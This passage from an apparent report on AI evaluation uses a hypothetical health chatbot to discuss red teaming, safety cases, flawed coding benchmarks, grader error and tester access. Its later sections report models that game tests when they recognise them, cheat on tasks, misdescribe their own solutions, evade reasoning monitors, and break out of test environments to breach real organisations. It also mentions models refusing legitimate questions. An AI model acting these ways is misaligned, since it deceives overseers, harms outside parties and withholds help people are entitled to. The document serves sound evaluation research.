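In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) turned the results for three of the applications into scores from 0 to 10. A higher score means a greater risk that the application won't do its job properly. The overall score is the worst of the three test scores.

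| Risk score | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **Overall** | **2.88** | **4.29** | **6.30** |

The scores can't show which application is best, because each had a different task. But each application did worst on a different kind of test. An assessor would have missed most of the meal planner's problems with only the field test, and would have overrated the TV guide with only the model test's scripted prompts. This is good but not conclusive evidence for using all three kinds of test. The pilot had only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, the meal planner's high score came from a small sample, and the researchers had not yet measured the uncertainty in any of the scores.

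Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the meal planner did badly on scripted prompts but pleased its users. The planner may handle single scripted questions poorly, the script may not resemble real use, or users may have missed mistakes that the annotators noticed. The last possibility would be the most worrying for a health chatbot, because a patient who doesn't know the right dose can't report that the chatbot gave the wrong one. The clinics would therefore need to have clinicians read the conversations, in addition to surveying patients' satisfaction.

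The pilot also supports keeping attack rates separate from rates in ordinary use. Annotators' scores for broken rules were higher in red teaming than in field testing for all three applications. The gap was small for the travel planner (3.9 against 3.4) and much larger for the TV guide (5.4 against 3.3). If the gap varies this much, no standard correction will turn an attack rate into an estimate for ordinary use.

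ARIA does not answer all of the impact analysts' questions. Each session in the pilot was one tester's dialogue with one application, so the pilot couldn't show how people change after a year of use. NIST says only that it may later extend the programme to broader effects, such as those on the workforce. NIST also says it did not design ARIA for oversight or certification. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual that sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation and could help other organisations run their own.

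Impact analysts can only use red-team findings that are shared with them. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes an exercise in NIST's ARIA program in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break leading AI systems. NIST reportedly never released the results.

### What each method misses

Red teamers look for a conversation that goes wrong, so they will miss harm that builds up over many conversations that each look fine. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 leaves a patient feeling so well informed that they skip a check-up. At 2,000,000 conversations a month, patients would skip 2,000 check-ups, though none of the transcripts would contain a wrong answer. Red teamers also cannot learn from any prompt that patients are becoming dependent on the chatbot or that the clinics will dismiss half their phone staff.

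Impact analysts can find these harms because they start with people's lives instead of the chatbot's answers. But they can only list harms they can imagine. Few would have predicted that OpenAI's voice model would start imitating its users, which testers discovered by talking to it. Mark Przybocki, the head of the NIST division that works on ARIA, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that red teaming and field testing can both reveal effects nobody knew about in advance, and that later evaluations can then measure them.

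Majumdar and colleagues propose widening red teaming to deal with the gap. They want red teams to examine both first-order effects, such as a biased or inaccurate answer, and second-order effects, such as changes in users' behaviour or in the workforce. Red teams would carry out the familiar attacks on the model and also examine the whole system over seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

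At the design stage, a red team might ask whether nurses will come to rely on the chatbot too much. During maintenance, it could check whether the monitoring produces so many false alarms that staff ignore it. Retiring the chatbot also carries risks, because if the clinics replace it with one that doesn't check for dangerous combinations of medicines, some patients will assume that the new one does too.

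Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, reach a similar view from 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events. They found that most exercises consist mainly of prompting a finished product to make it misbehave. They think this testing is valuable but leaves out the organisation that built the system and the society that will use it. They point to research on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger that examined how ordinary working routines can contribute to disaster.

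Singh and colleagues also object to the public's limited role. People at these events can criticise systems that companies have already built but have no direct say in those still in development. Singh and colleagues ask whether such an event protects the public or uses it as a resource, though they accept that participants learn how AI fails. They want a public discussion about what level of safety people can reasonably expect, starting from the harms they experience in everyday life.

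The two works agree on a great deal, but both have authors from the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Majumdar and colleagues also propose their approach but don't test it. They acknowledge that it would be hard to coordinate and that methods from computer security may not transfer well to AI.

Somebody should examine the whole system, but red teamers should not necessarily do all of it. Someone who is good at breaking filters may know nothing about how clinics hire staff. A law that requires red teaming will also be harder to enforce if the term comes to include forecasts of unemployment. Two teams required to exchange findings could together examine the whole system, with each doing the part it is good at.

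### What developers report about social impacts

A combined assessment of the chatbot would need information from the developer of the underlying model. Developers usually publish some of it in a system card or model card, which describes a model and its test results. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. Their study covered the seven technical categories in Solaiman's checklist.

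In each category, a report got 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with too little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers collected the evidence. They found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each category, but they counted developers' reports even if those didn't cover social impacts at all.

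The averages for three large developers show which impacts their reports usually covered:

| Category | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 2.0 | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Sensitive content | 2.0 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| Unequal performance | 1.33 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| Privacy | 1.27 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Environmental costs | 1.13 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Financial costs | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
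| Data and moderation labour | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0 |

Sensitive content, including hate speech, received the most consistent attention across all the reports. It is also the easiest category for red teamers to test by prompting a model. Only about 8% of developers' reports discussed the people who label data and moderate content.

Some of these gaps exist because there is no good way to measure the impact, but that can't explain the decline in environmental reporting. The average environmental score fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. Reuel and colleagues also held ten interviews with people from organisations that develop models. One said that companies avoid the topic of the environment because it has become "a touchy subject". Another said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business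 figures or are compulsory.

The 2026 version of the study covers models released up to September 2025. The overall average rose from 0.28 to 0.66 in the last quarter, but only 11 models came out then, so the improvement may not last. The score for data and moderation labour was still zero.

These scores measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the evaluation was. They also leave out effects on jobs, trust and inequality, which depend on how people use a model. So the clinics would learn little about the chatbot's effects on their patients, even from a perfect score. The company can fill some gaps itself, for instance by testing the chatbot in every language its patients use. But only the model's developer can say how much electricity the training took or how it treated the workers who labelled the data.

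### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case, the structured argument introduced earlier, is a natural place to bring all this evidence together. It starts with a claim about a particular use, such as "the chatbot is acceptably safe for clinics where a nurse is always on duty". The company divides this into smaller claims that evidence can support or refute. For the chatbot, they might include these:

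| Claim | Main evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| It gives no more than 20 harmful answers a month about chest pain. | Clinicians' review of real conversations | A higher rate in a later sample |
| No language group has more than twice the average failure rate. | The same review, divided by language | Too few conversations in some languages |
| Someone with one evening to spend can't obtain a lethal dose. | The red team's record of time and attempts | A working attack that someone posts online |
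| Nurses can handle the cases it passes to them. | Staffing and waiting times in a trial | A busy winter |

The impact analysis sets the limits in the claims, and the red team and the field data show whether the chatbot stays within them. The company also has to explain why the smaller claims together justify the main one. The overall case can be weaker than any single piece of its evidence suggests. If the main claim needs all four smaller claims to be true, and each is independently 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is only about 81%.

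Slow harms need a different kind of claim, because nobody can show before launch that patients won't become dependent on the chatbot. The company could instead claim that it would notice a fall in check-ups within three months and could then switch the chatbot off. The evidence would be a monitoring plan and a rehearsal of the shutdown, both of which the company can produce before launch.

A company writing its own safety case may choose only claims that it can support. Readers can compare the claims with the list of harms in the impact analysis and ask why any harms are not covered. The red team can also attack the argument by looking for a situation in which every claim is true but a patient is still harmed. For example, the chatbot may tell a patient to call a nurse when the patient has no phone credit, and no claim in the table above covers this situation.

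### Should catastrophic risks have a separate assessment?

Tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, are mostly separate from work on social impacts. Reuel and colleagues excluded reports by the UK AI Security Institute and similar testers from their data because those reports covered subjects such as biosecurity.

There are two good reasons for this separation. First, a monthly estimate like the one for chest pain needs a record of past cases, which doesn't exist for a catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose someone guesses that a model has a one-in-a-million chance each month of causing an event that kills a million people. That adds one expected death a month to the total. If the guess is off by a factor of 100, the true figure could be 100 deaths or 0.01, so the total would depend mostly on the guess. Second, adding up the harms could let a company offset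 a small chance of disaster against a large number of satisfied patients.

The two also involve different work. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires specialists who can keep dangerous details secret, whereas a good impact analysis involves the public. The testers cannot run a field trial of a weapon, and they may have to test long before launch because someone could steal a dangerous model before its release.

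But separating the two completely also causes problems. The same filters often deal with both kinds of risk, so a strict rule against discussing toxins could stop a nurse from getting help with a poisoned child. Focusing on one risk can also mean neglecting another, as the UK institute's team found when one model's biological safeguards took far longer to break than its other safeguards. Even the estimate of catastrophic risk depends on questions that impact analysts are used to asking, such as how many people have the skill to use a dangerous answer and who might notice them trying.

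The most sensible arrangement is probably to keep the tests separate but have one body consider the results together. A catastrophic risk above an agreed limit would block the launch, whatever the product's benefits. Below the limit, the body would weigh the benefits against the harms. ARIA's television task suggests that the two groups could share some methods without sharing dangerous information, because testers can practise extracting a secret from a chatbot when the secret is only how a television series ends.

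The company behind the health chatbot would rarely need its own biological weapons specialists. It could rely on the model developer's tests, as long as it checked that its own instructions and drug database hadn't weakened the safeguards the developer tested.

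## How can anyone tell whether the tests themselves are sound?

Suppose a red team reports that 2% of its attacks on the health chatbot succeeded. That figure depends on which questions the team asked, how hard it tried, which program graded the replies and how the chatbot behaves during testing. Evaluation robustness is the degree to which a conclusion holds when these factors change. Evaluators can check each factor, though some checks are much better than others.

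### Choosing the claim before the test

Evaluators often start with whatever test they already have. The chatbot company might give its product a medical licensing exam because the questions exist and a computer can mark the answers. The score would measure what the chatbot knows, but not whether it asks a patient with chest pain about other symptoms, which is what the clinics need to know.

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, recommend the opposite order, in which auditors write down a precise claim before choosing any test. Their paper is about whether AI systems keep behaving acceptably when inputs or conditions change, so the claim names the system, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions it should withstand and the result that would count as acceptable. For the chatbot, the claim might be "Version 3, with its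 filter on, asks about warning signs in at least 99% of conversations about chest pain, including misspelt ones." Auditors could support that claim with simulated conversations that include misspelt messages, but not with an exam.

To find out what such an audit should cover, Owotogbe and colleagues screened 2,890 publications, kept 74 and drew 43 requirements from them. They asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. About 81% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree", and no requirement was rejected. After two respondents pointed out that the list omitted outside suppliers, the researchers added a 44th requirement, that auditors identify the external models, data and services a system relies on and state how limited access to them weakens the conclusion. The chatbot company would need this requirement because it licenses its model from another developer.

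The requirements make a sensible checklist, but nobody has yet tried them in a real audit, and the survey is weak evidence that they would work. Only 143 of the 1,720 people invited replied, 57% of the final sample were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness. Most people would also agree with some of the requirements anyway, such as that an audit should document its findings. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't show that the list improves audits or that two auditors using it would reach similar conclusions.

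### Making sure the testers tried hard enough

A low score on a capability test can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the effort to bring out everything a model can do, and a broken tool or a badly configured computer can ruin it.

One check is to reproduce someone else's result. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, did this before comparing models on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability. According to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS reproduced the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. It also fixed several faults in the testing software and published details of its hardware, which can affect scores. Reproducing results in this way can expose a set-up that is worse than the developer's, but not a weakness that both share.

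Problems with tools can also affect trials with people. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology tasks. The teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic thought might come from the product and its tools rather than from limits in the model's ability. The results may therefore understate what a team with better tools could achieve with the model.

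Evaluators can also increase the testing effort and see whether the result changes. If the chatbot's testers find three faults in 10 hours, seven in 20 and fifteen in 40, they haven't finished. If they find eight in 40 hours and no more in the next 40, they may have found most of what their methods can reveal.

Another option is for the company to secretly plant 20 faults in a copy of the chatbot and count how many the red team finds. If the team finds only 12, it has missed 40%, and a report that it found no faults in the real chatbot deserves less trust. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, though, which is hard to judge when nobody knows what the real ones are.

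### Faulty questions and leaked answers

OpenAI's audits of two programming tests show how many bad questions can remain in a test used across the industry. SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024, contains 500 problems from real software projects. A model receives a description of a problem and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. Three experts reviewed each problem before release.

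OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Reviewers judged 59.4% of them seriously flawed. In one case, the hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix with a different name failed. In another, the tests covered three faults, only one of which was in the description.

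The answers had also leaked, because all the problems came from public code, which developers use to train their models. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test whether three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized the problems, with up to 15 turns of questioning per problem. Another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away the answer. All three tested models could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, in a few cases word for word.

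OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500 | 731 in the public set |
| Examined closely | 138 that a model often failed | 286 that an automatic filter flagged |
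| Reviewers | At least six engineers per problem | Five engineers per problem, and separately AI agents with a human researcher |
| Judged faulty | About 82 | 249 by the engineers, 200 by the agents and researcher |
| Best score before the audit | 80.9% | 80.3% |

Faults in a test can lower or raise a model's score. If no model could fairly solve the 82 faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified, the highest fair score would be about 84%, so a model at 80.9% would have almost no room to improve. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible, probably with the help of material it had memorized in training.

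A score of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro means passing about 587 problems. Even by the lower count of faulty problems, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of those passes were on faulty ones. Some hidden tests were so incomplete that an unfinished fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all problems, and the agent review did so in 4.1%.

OpenAI has a stake in how people judge programming tests, because its models are scored on them. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, found that 15% to 24% of the cases were unsolvable as written. That is lower than OpenAI's estimate of about 30%, but OpenAI also counted problems that were too easy to pass. OpenAI's figure could be too low, because its reviewers examined only the problems the filter had flagged.

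The chatbot company should have clinicians check a random sample of passed answers as well as the failures, because reviewers who look only at failures will find questions that are unfairly hard but miss those that are too easy. It should also keep some of its attacks private and write new ones for each round, since engineers who have seen an attack may block its exact wording without fixing the underlying weakness. If the chatbot resists all the old attacks but fails against new ones of similar difficulty, the old test is no longer useful.

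### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Even a fairly accurate grader can give a badly wrong success rate when successes are rare. Suppose the red team makes 10,000 attacks on the chatbot and 200 of them, or 2%, actually succeed. The grader catches 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 3% of the failures. It therefore counts 474 successes, of which 180 are real and 294 are false, giving a success rate of about 4.7% instead of 2%.

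- It correctly flags 0.90 × 200 = 180 successes.
- It wrongly flags 0.03 × 9,800 = 294 failures.
- It reports 180 + 294 = 474 successes, or about 4.7%.

The grader rarely misjudges a reply, but there are 49 failed attempts for every real success, so most of the replies it flags are harmless and the reported success rate is more than twice the true one.

If the company knows how often the grader errs, it can work backwards. Let p be the true success rate, s the share of successes the grader catches and f the share of failures it wrongly flags. The apparent rate a is then:

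a = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (a − f) / (s − f) = (0.0474 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.0174 / 0.87 = 0.02

This recovers the true rate of 2%, but only because the example supplies the exact error rates. In practice, clinicians would have to estimate them by grading a sample of replies themselves. If they read 500 harmless replies and found that the grader had flagged 15, its actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8% to 4.9%. The formula gives a success rate of 3.3% at the low end of that range and a negative rate, which is impossible, at the high end. So 500 replies aren't enough to show whether the chatbot has a serious problem or almost none.

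It would be better for clinicians to read all 474 flagged replies and discard the false alarms. That would leave 180 real successes. Dividing 180 by 0.90, the share of successes the grader catches, gives an estimated total of 200. The company would still need to estimate that share, which it could do by running the grader on a few hundred replies that clinicians had already judged harmful.

People who check graders can make mistakes too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) describes skimming attempts by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that a grader had marked as cheating. The grader seemed wrong based on what the model wrote, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions and the grader was right. This is another reason to check an agent's actions as well as its account of them.

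### When the model recognises the test

A model may recognise that a situation is artificial, which evaluators call evaluation awareness, and then act differently. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they also found that models were less likely to act covertly when aware of being tested, so they couldn't rule out that the model had partly learned to recognise tests.

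Tests can understate how often a model misbehaves if it recognises some of them as tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test conversations, recognises a share r of them as tests and always behaves well in those. Its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't suspect a test is 1% / (1 − r), which is about 1.7% if r is 40% and 10% if r is 90%. If the model recognises every test, the results give no information about how it behaves elsewhere.

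Recent models recognise tests more often. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal workings reviewed each test transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

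OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that the laboratory Neo Research found evaluation awareness in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026), Chinese models went from showing almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

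Measurements of whether a model is aware of being tested are uncertain. One of Anthropic's measures showed more awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 than in recent models and another showed less, according to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of the model's system card. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so searching its written reasoning for the word "test" will miss some cases.

A more important criticism, from the blogger cheema, is that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 recognises tests but says little about how much this changes its behaviour, or in which direction. A recognition rate of 43% is harmless if the model acts the same way whether or not it recognises the test.

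Evaluators can measure how knowing about a test changes a model's behaviour by running the same test twice and telling the model in only one version that it is being tested. The blogger peralice did this with a task that tempts models to cheat, adding one line to say that it was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. These figures are tentative because the experiment took only a couple of days and, since such measurements are expensive, covered only this one change to the instructions. The method also misses the effect in a model that already suspects a test in both versions, because the results will show no difference.

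The other check is to compare tests with real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study of whether six models heeded warnings they came across while working. The researchers compared a test with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. To OpenAI's surprise, all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. In 57% to 84% of the test runs, their reasoning included a statement that they were being evaluated, compared with 5% to 24% of real cases.

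The models seem to have done worse because they often guessed the test's purpose wrong. They succeeded 61% of the time when they worked out that it was about heeding warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, which would be a reason to ignore the warning. The researchers caution that they could only roughly match test situations with real ones, and that six models is a small sample.

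Together with the Apollo study, this means nobody can apply a standard correction for evaluation awareness. The health chatbot might be more careful about doses when a prompt looks like a test, and look safer than it is. Or it might respond as if the testers want it to refuse, turn away a worried parent with a legitimate question, and look worse than it is. The company would have to compare its test results with clinicians' reviews of real conversations to find out which.

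Making tests more realistic also helps, but only temporarily. According to Infobae, OpenAI said in December 2026 that each generation of models is better at spotting invented data and inconsistent replies from simulated tools, so an environment that fools one generation may not fool the next. The company now combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and with AI agents that search for bad behaviour. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that what the agents find depends on their access and resources, and that their findings do not show how often a problem occurs in practice.

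### When the model cheats

A model can also get a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, encountered this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

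The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do, but counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do the task honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR instead relied on other test scores and the general trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

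When a model reaches an answer in an unintended way, the best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. Anthropic did this for some results in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. It had found 11 more such cases when a multi-agent version of the model took BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and repeated those problems, and the model still got eight of the 11 right. Marking all 11 as wrong would have understated the model's ability, though 11 problems are too few to estimate the size of this effect in general.

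Rerunning a task works only if evaluators notice the cheating. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' own histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Their scores alone wouldn't have revealed this, so evaluators have to read what the model did, especially when it suddenly succeeds at something hard. They should also state the rules clearly, because METR believes the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat.

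METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, since that suggested OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It warned that if later models appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection. There is already some reason for concern because, according to thezvi, the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra says that in some tests the model is better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

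### Checking that the tested version is the released one

Outside evaluators usually have to start before a model is finished. Thezvi points out that METR tested an early relative of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. For a capability test, this is the safer kind of mismatch, because the released model can probably do less than the results suggest. If the released version had been stronger, the test could have missed a dangerous ability.

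The results of safeguard tests are even less likely to carry over. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A red team that failed to get past Fable's safeguards would have learned little about Mythos.

A report should therefore list everything the developer changed after testing, as well as the version that the evaluators tested. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, can show whether the released model file matches the one tested. The chatbot company can't calculate one for a model that it reaches over the internet. It can instead send the live chatbot the same 200 questions every week, several times each, and investigate if the pattern of answers shifts. A shift shows that something has changed, but this check can miss some changes.

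### Keeping the test from harming anyone

Testing a powerful agent can cause damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's report on the attack, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored.

Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests since April. Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches during tests.

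Developers responded mainly by pausing work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, Anthropic said that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After further incidents, OpenAI said in September that it would pause other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools, and resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. These pauses reduce the immediate danger, but evaluators can't learn more about a model while its testing is paused.

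A containment failure can make a test's results unsound as well as endanger bystanders. An agent that gets out of its test environment has information and tools that the evaluators never meant to give it, so its score no longer measures what they intended. An agent that attacks the scoring system may be able to change its score. Evaluators should therefore treat any breach as a reason to discard the affected results, as well as an incident to report.

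Strict containment can make a test easier to recognise. In the simulated booking system that keeps real patients safe, the chatbot may notice that no patient ever phones to complain and that every record dates from the same week. The testers can make the simulation more convincing, but they shouldn't connect it to real patients' appointments. They will have to accept some doubt about the result and watch the chatbot closely when the clinics first let it change a real booking.

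## Who should do the testing, and what must they be free to see and publish?

The company that makes the health chatbot could run every check in the previous section itself, but the clinics would then have to rely on its own account of the results. If it brings in outsiders, it has to decide what to show them and what they may tell the clinics. Anthropic faced the same decision in October 2026, when it let outside evaluators into its offices. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic said such people need expertise, independence, enough access and the freedom to publish. Every kind of tester falls short on at least one of these.

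| Testers | Expertise | Access | Independence | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Knows the system best | Usually full | Lowest | The company decides |
| Paid contractor | Chosen to suit the risk | Set by contract | Relies on the company for pay and future work | Often needs approval |
| Government institute | Strong on national security | Usually by agreement | No commercial tie, but answers to politicians | May withhold results |
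| Embedded evaluator | Strong on advanced models | Up to an employee's level | Usually chosen by the company | Can publish conclusions, but not all the evidence |
| Uninvited researcher | Varies widely | Same as any customer | Highest | Free, apart from legal risk |

An in-house team can test a model every day while it is in training and ask the engineers why something changed. However, a team member who finds a serious fault may delay a launch the employer badly wants. Colleagues also tend to share assumptions. Outside testers discovered that OpenAI's voice model sometimes imitated its users.

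Contractors bring skills the company lacks, but the company sets the terms of their work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes contractors who run their own tests, others who review OpenAI's methods, and subject experts who try the model on realistic tasks. OpenAI ran an experiment to find out how dangerous a criminal could make gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, by training it further. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked them to criticise its method. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

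In the same document, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts, which required contractors to get written approval before publishing and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. A contractor who found before launch that a model could help a poisoner would therefore have needed OpenAI's permission to tell anyone outside the company. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved several detailed reports. But readers can't know whether there were others it didn't approve.

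Government institutes don't need a developer's fees, and they may have unpublished knowledge about weapons. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British institutes as well as private testers. It gave its outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and the candidates for final release. But an institute that needs a developer's agreement to test can lose its access, and its government may not want the results published. The UK institute published its best-known figures on how long jailbreaks took without naming the systems, and NIST reportedly never released the results of one large red-teaming exercise.

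Researchers not invited by the developer can publish embarrassing results without anyone's permission. But they can usually test a product only after it goes on sale, and only through the same app or API as other customers.

### What testers can learn at each level of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, testers can only send queries and read the replies. White-box access lets them examine and change the model's internal workings. Outside-the-box access gives them records of how the developer built, tested and released the model.

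| Access | What testers can do | What they could conclude about the health chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Attack the product as a customer would | Whether people with similar skill and time could get a lethal dose |
| Model internals | Search for attacks mathematically, retrain the model, study its calculations | Whether the model knows the dose even though it refuses to give it |
| Development records | Read training data, code, internal test results and incident reports | Whether the developer knew about the fault and what it did |

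Casper and colleagues give several reasons why queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. There are far too many possible messages to try, so testers end up with a list of examples and little understanding of what connects them. Testers also can't test the parts of a system separately. If the chatbot refuses to give a dose, they can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer, so they don't know what would happen if the filter failed. A model may also score well because the test questions were in its training data. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanation may not describe how it reached the answer.

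With access to the internals, testers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. If a few hours of fine-tuning remove its refusals and it then gives accurate lethal doses, the model already had that knowledge, which testers could not have learned from its refusals alone. Testers can also calculate which small changes to a message would push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing. Development records help them decide where to look. For example, an internal report that the filter works poorly in Vietnamese could save them weeks.

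More access can only add to what testers can find, since anyone who can inspect a model's internals can also query it. The argument against giving it is that someone might steal or leak valuable models and training methods. Attackers also target evaluators. In *Updates*, a list of its publications, METR reports that in 2026 attackers stole a digital key it used for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Casper and colleagues answer that testers don't need their own copy of a model. They can analyse it remotely through a controlled connection or work in a secure room at the company, and contracts can set penalties for leaks.

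Query access is still enough to test whether a patient's relative with one evening to spend can get past a model's safeguards, since that person will never see the internals. Microsoft's red team often did just as well with basic attacks as with more complex ones. But query access can't support the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

Testers' access to models has improved. The group that became METR tested an early version of GPT-4 in 2023 and concluded that, to judge the model reliably, it would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning. For GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let biology and cybersecurity testers use versions with and without safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, to look for signs that it was deliberately underperforming.

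According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models in early 2026 and shared private information on how they themselves used and monitored AI. Testers can answer some questions only by consulting staff and documents. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied partly on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

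Good access is of limited use if testers have too little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

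### Anthropic's scheme of October 2026

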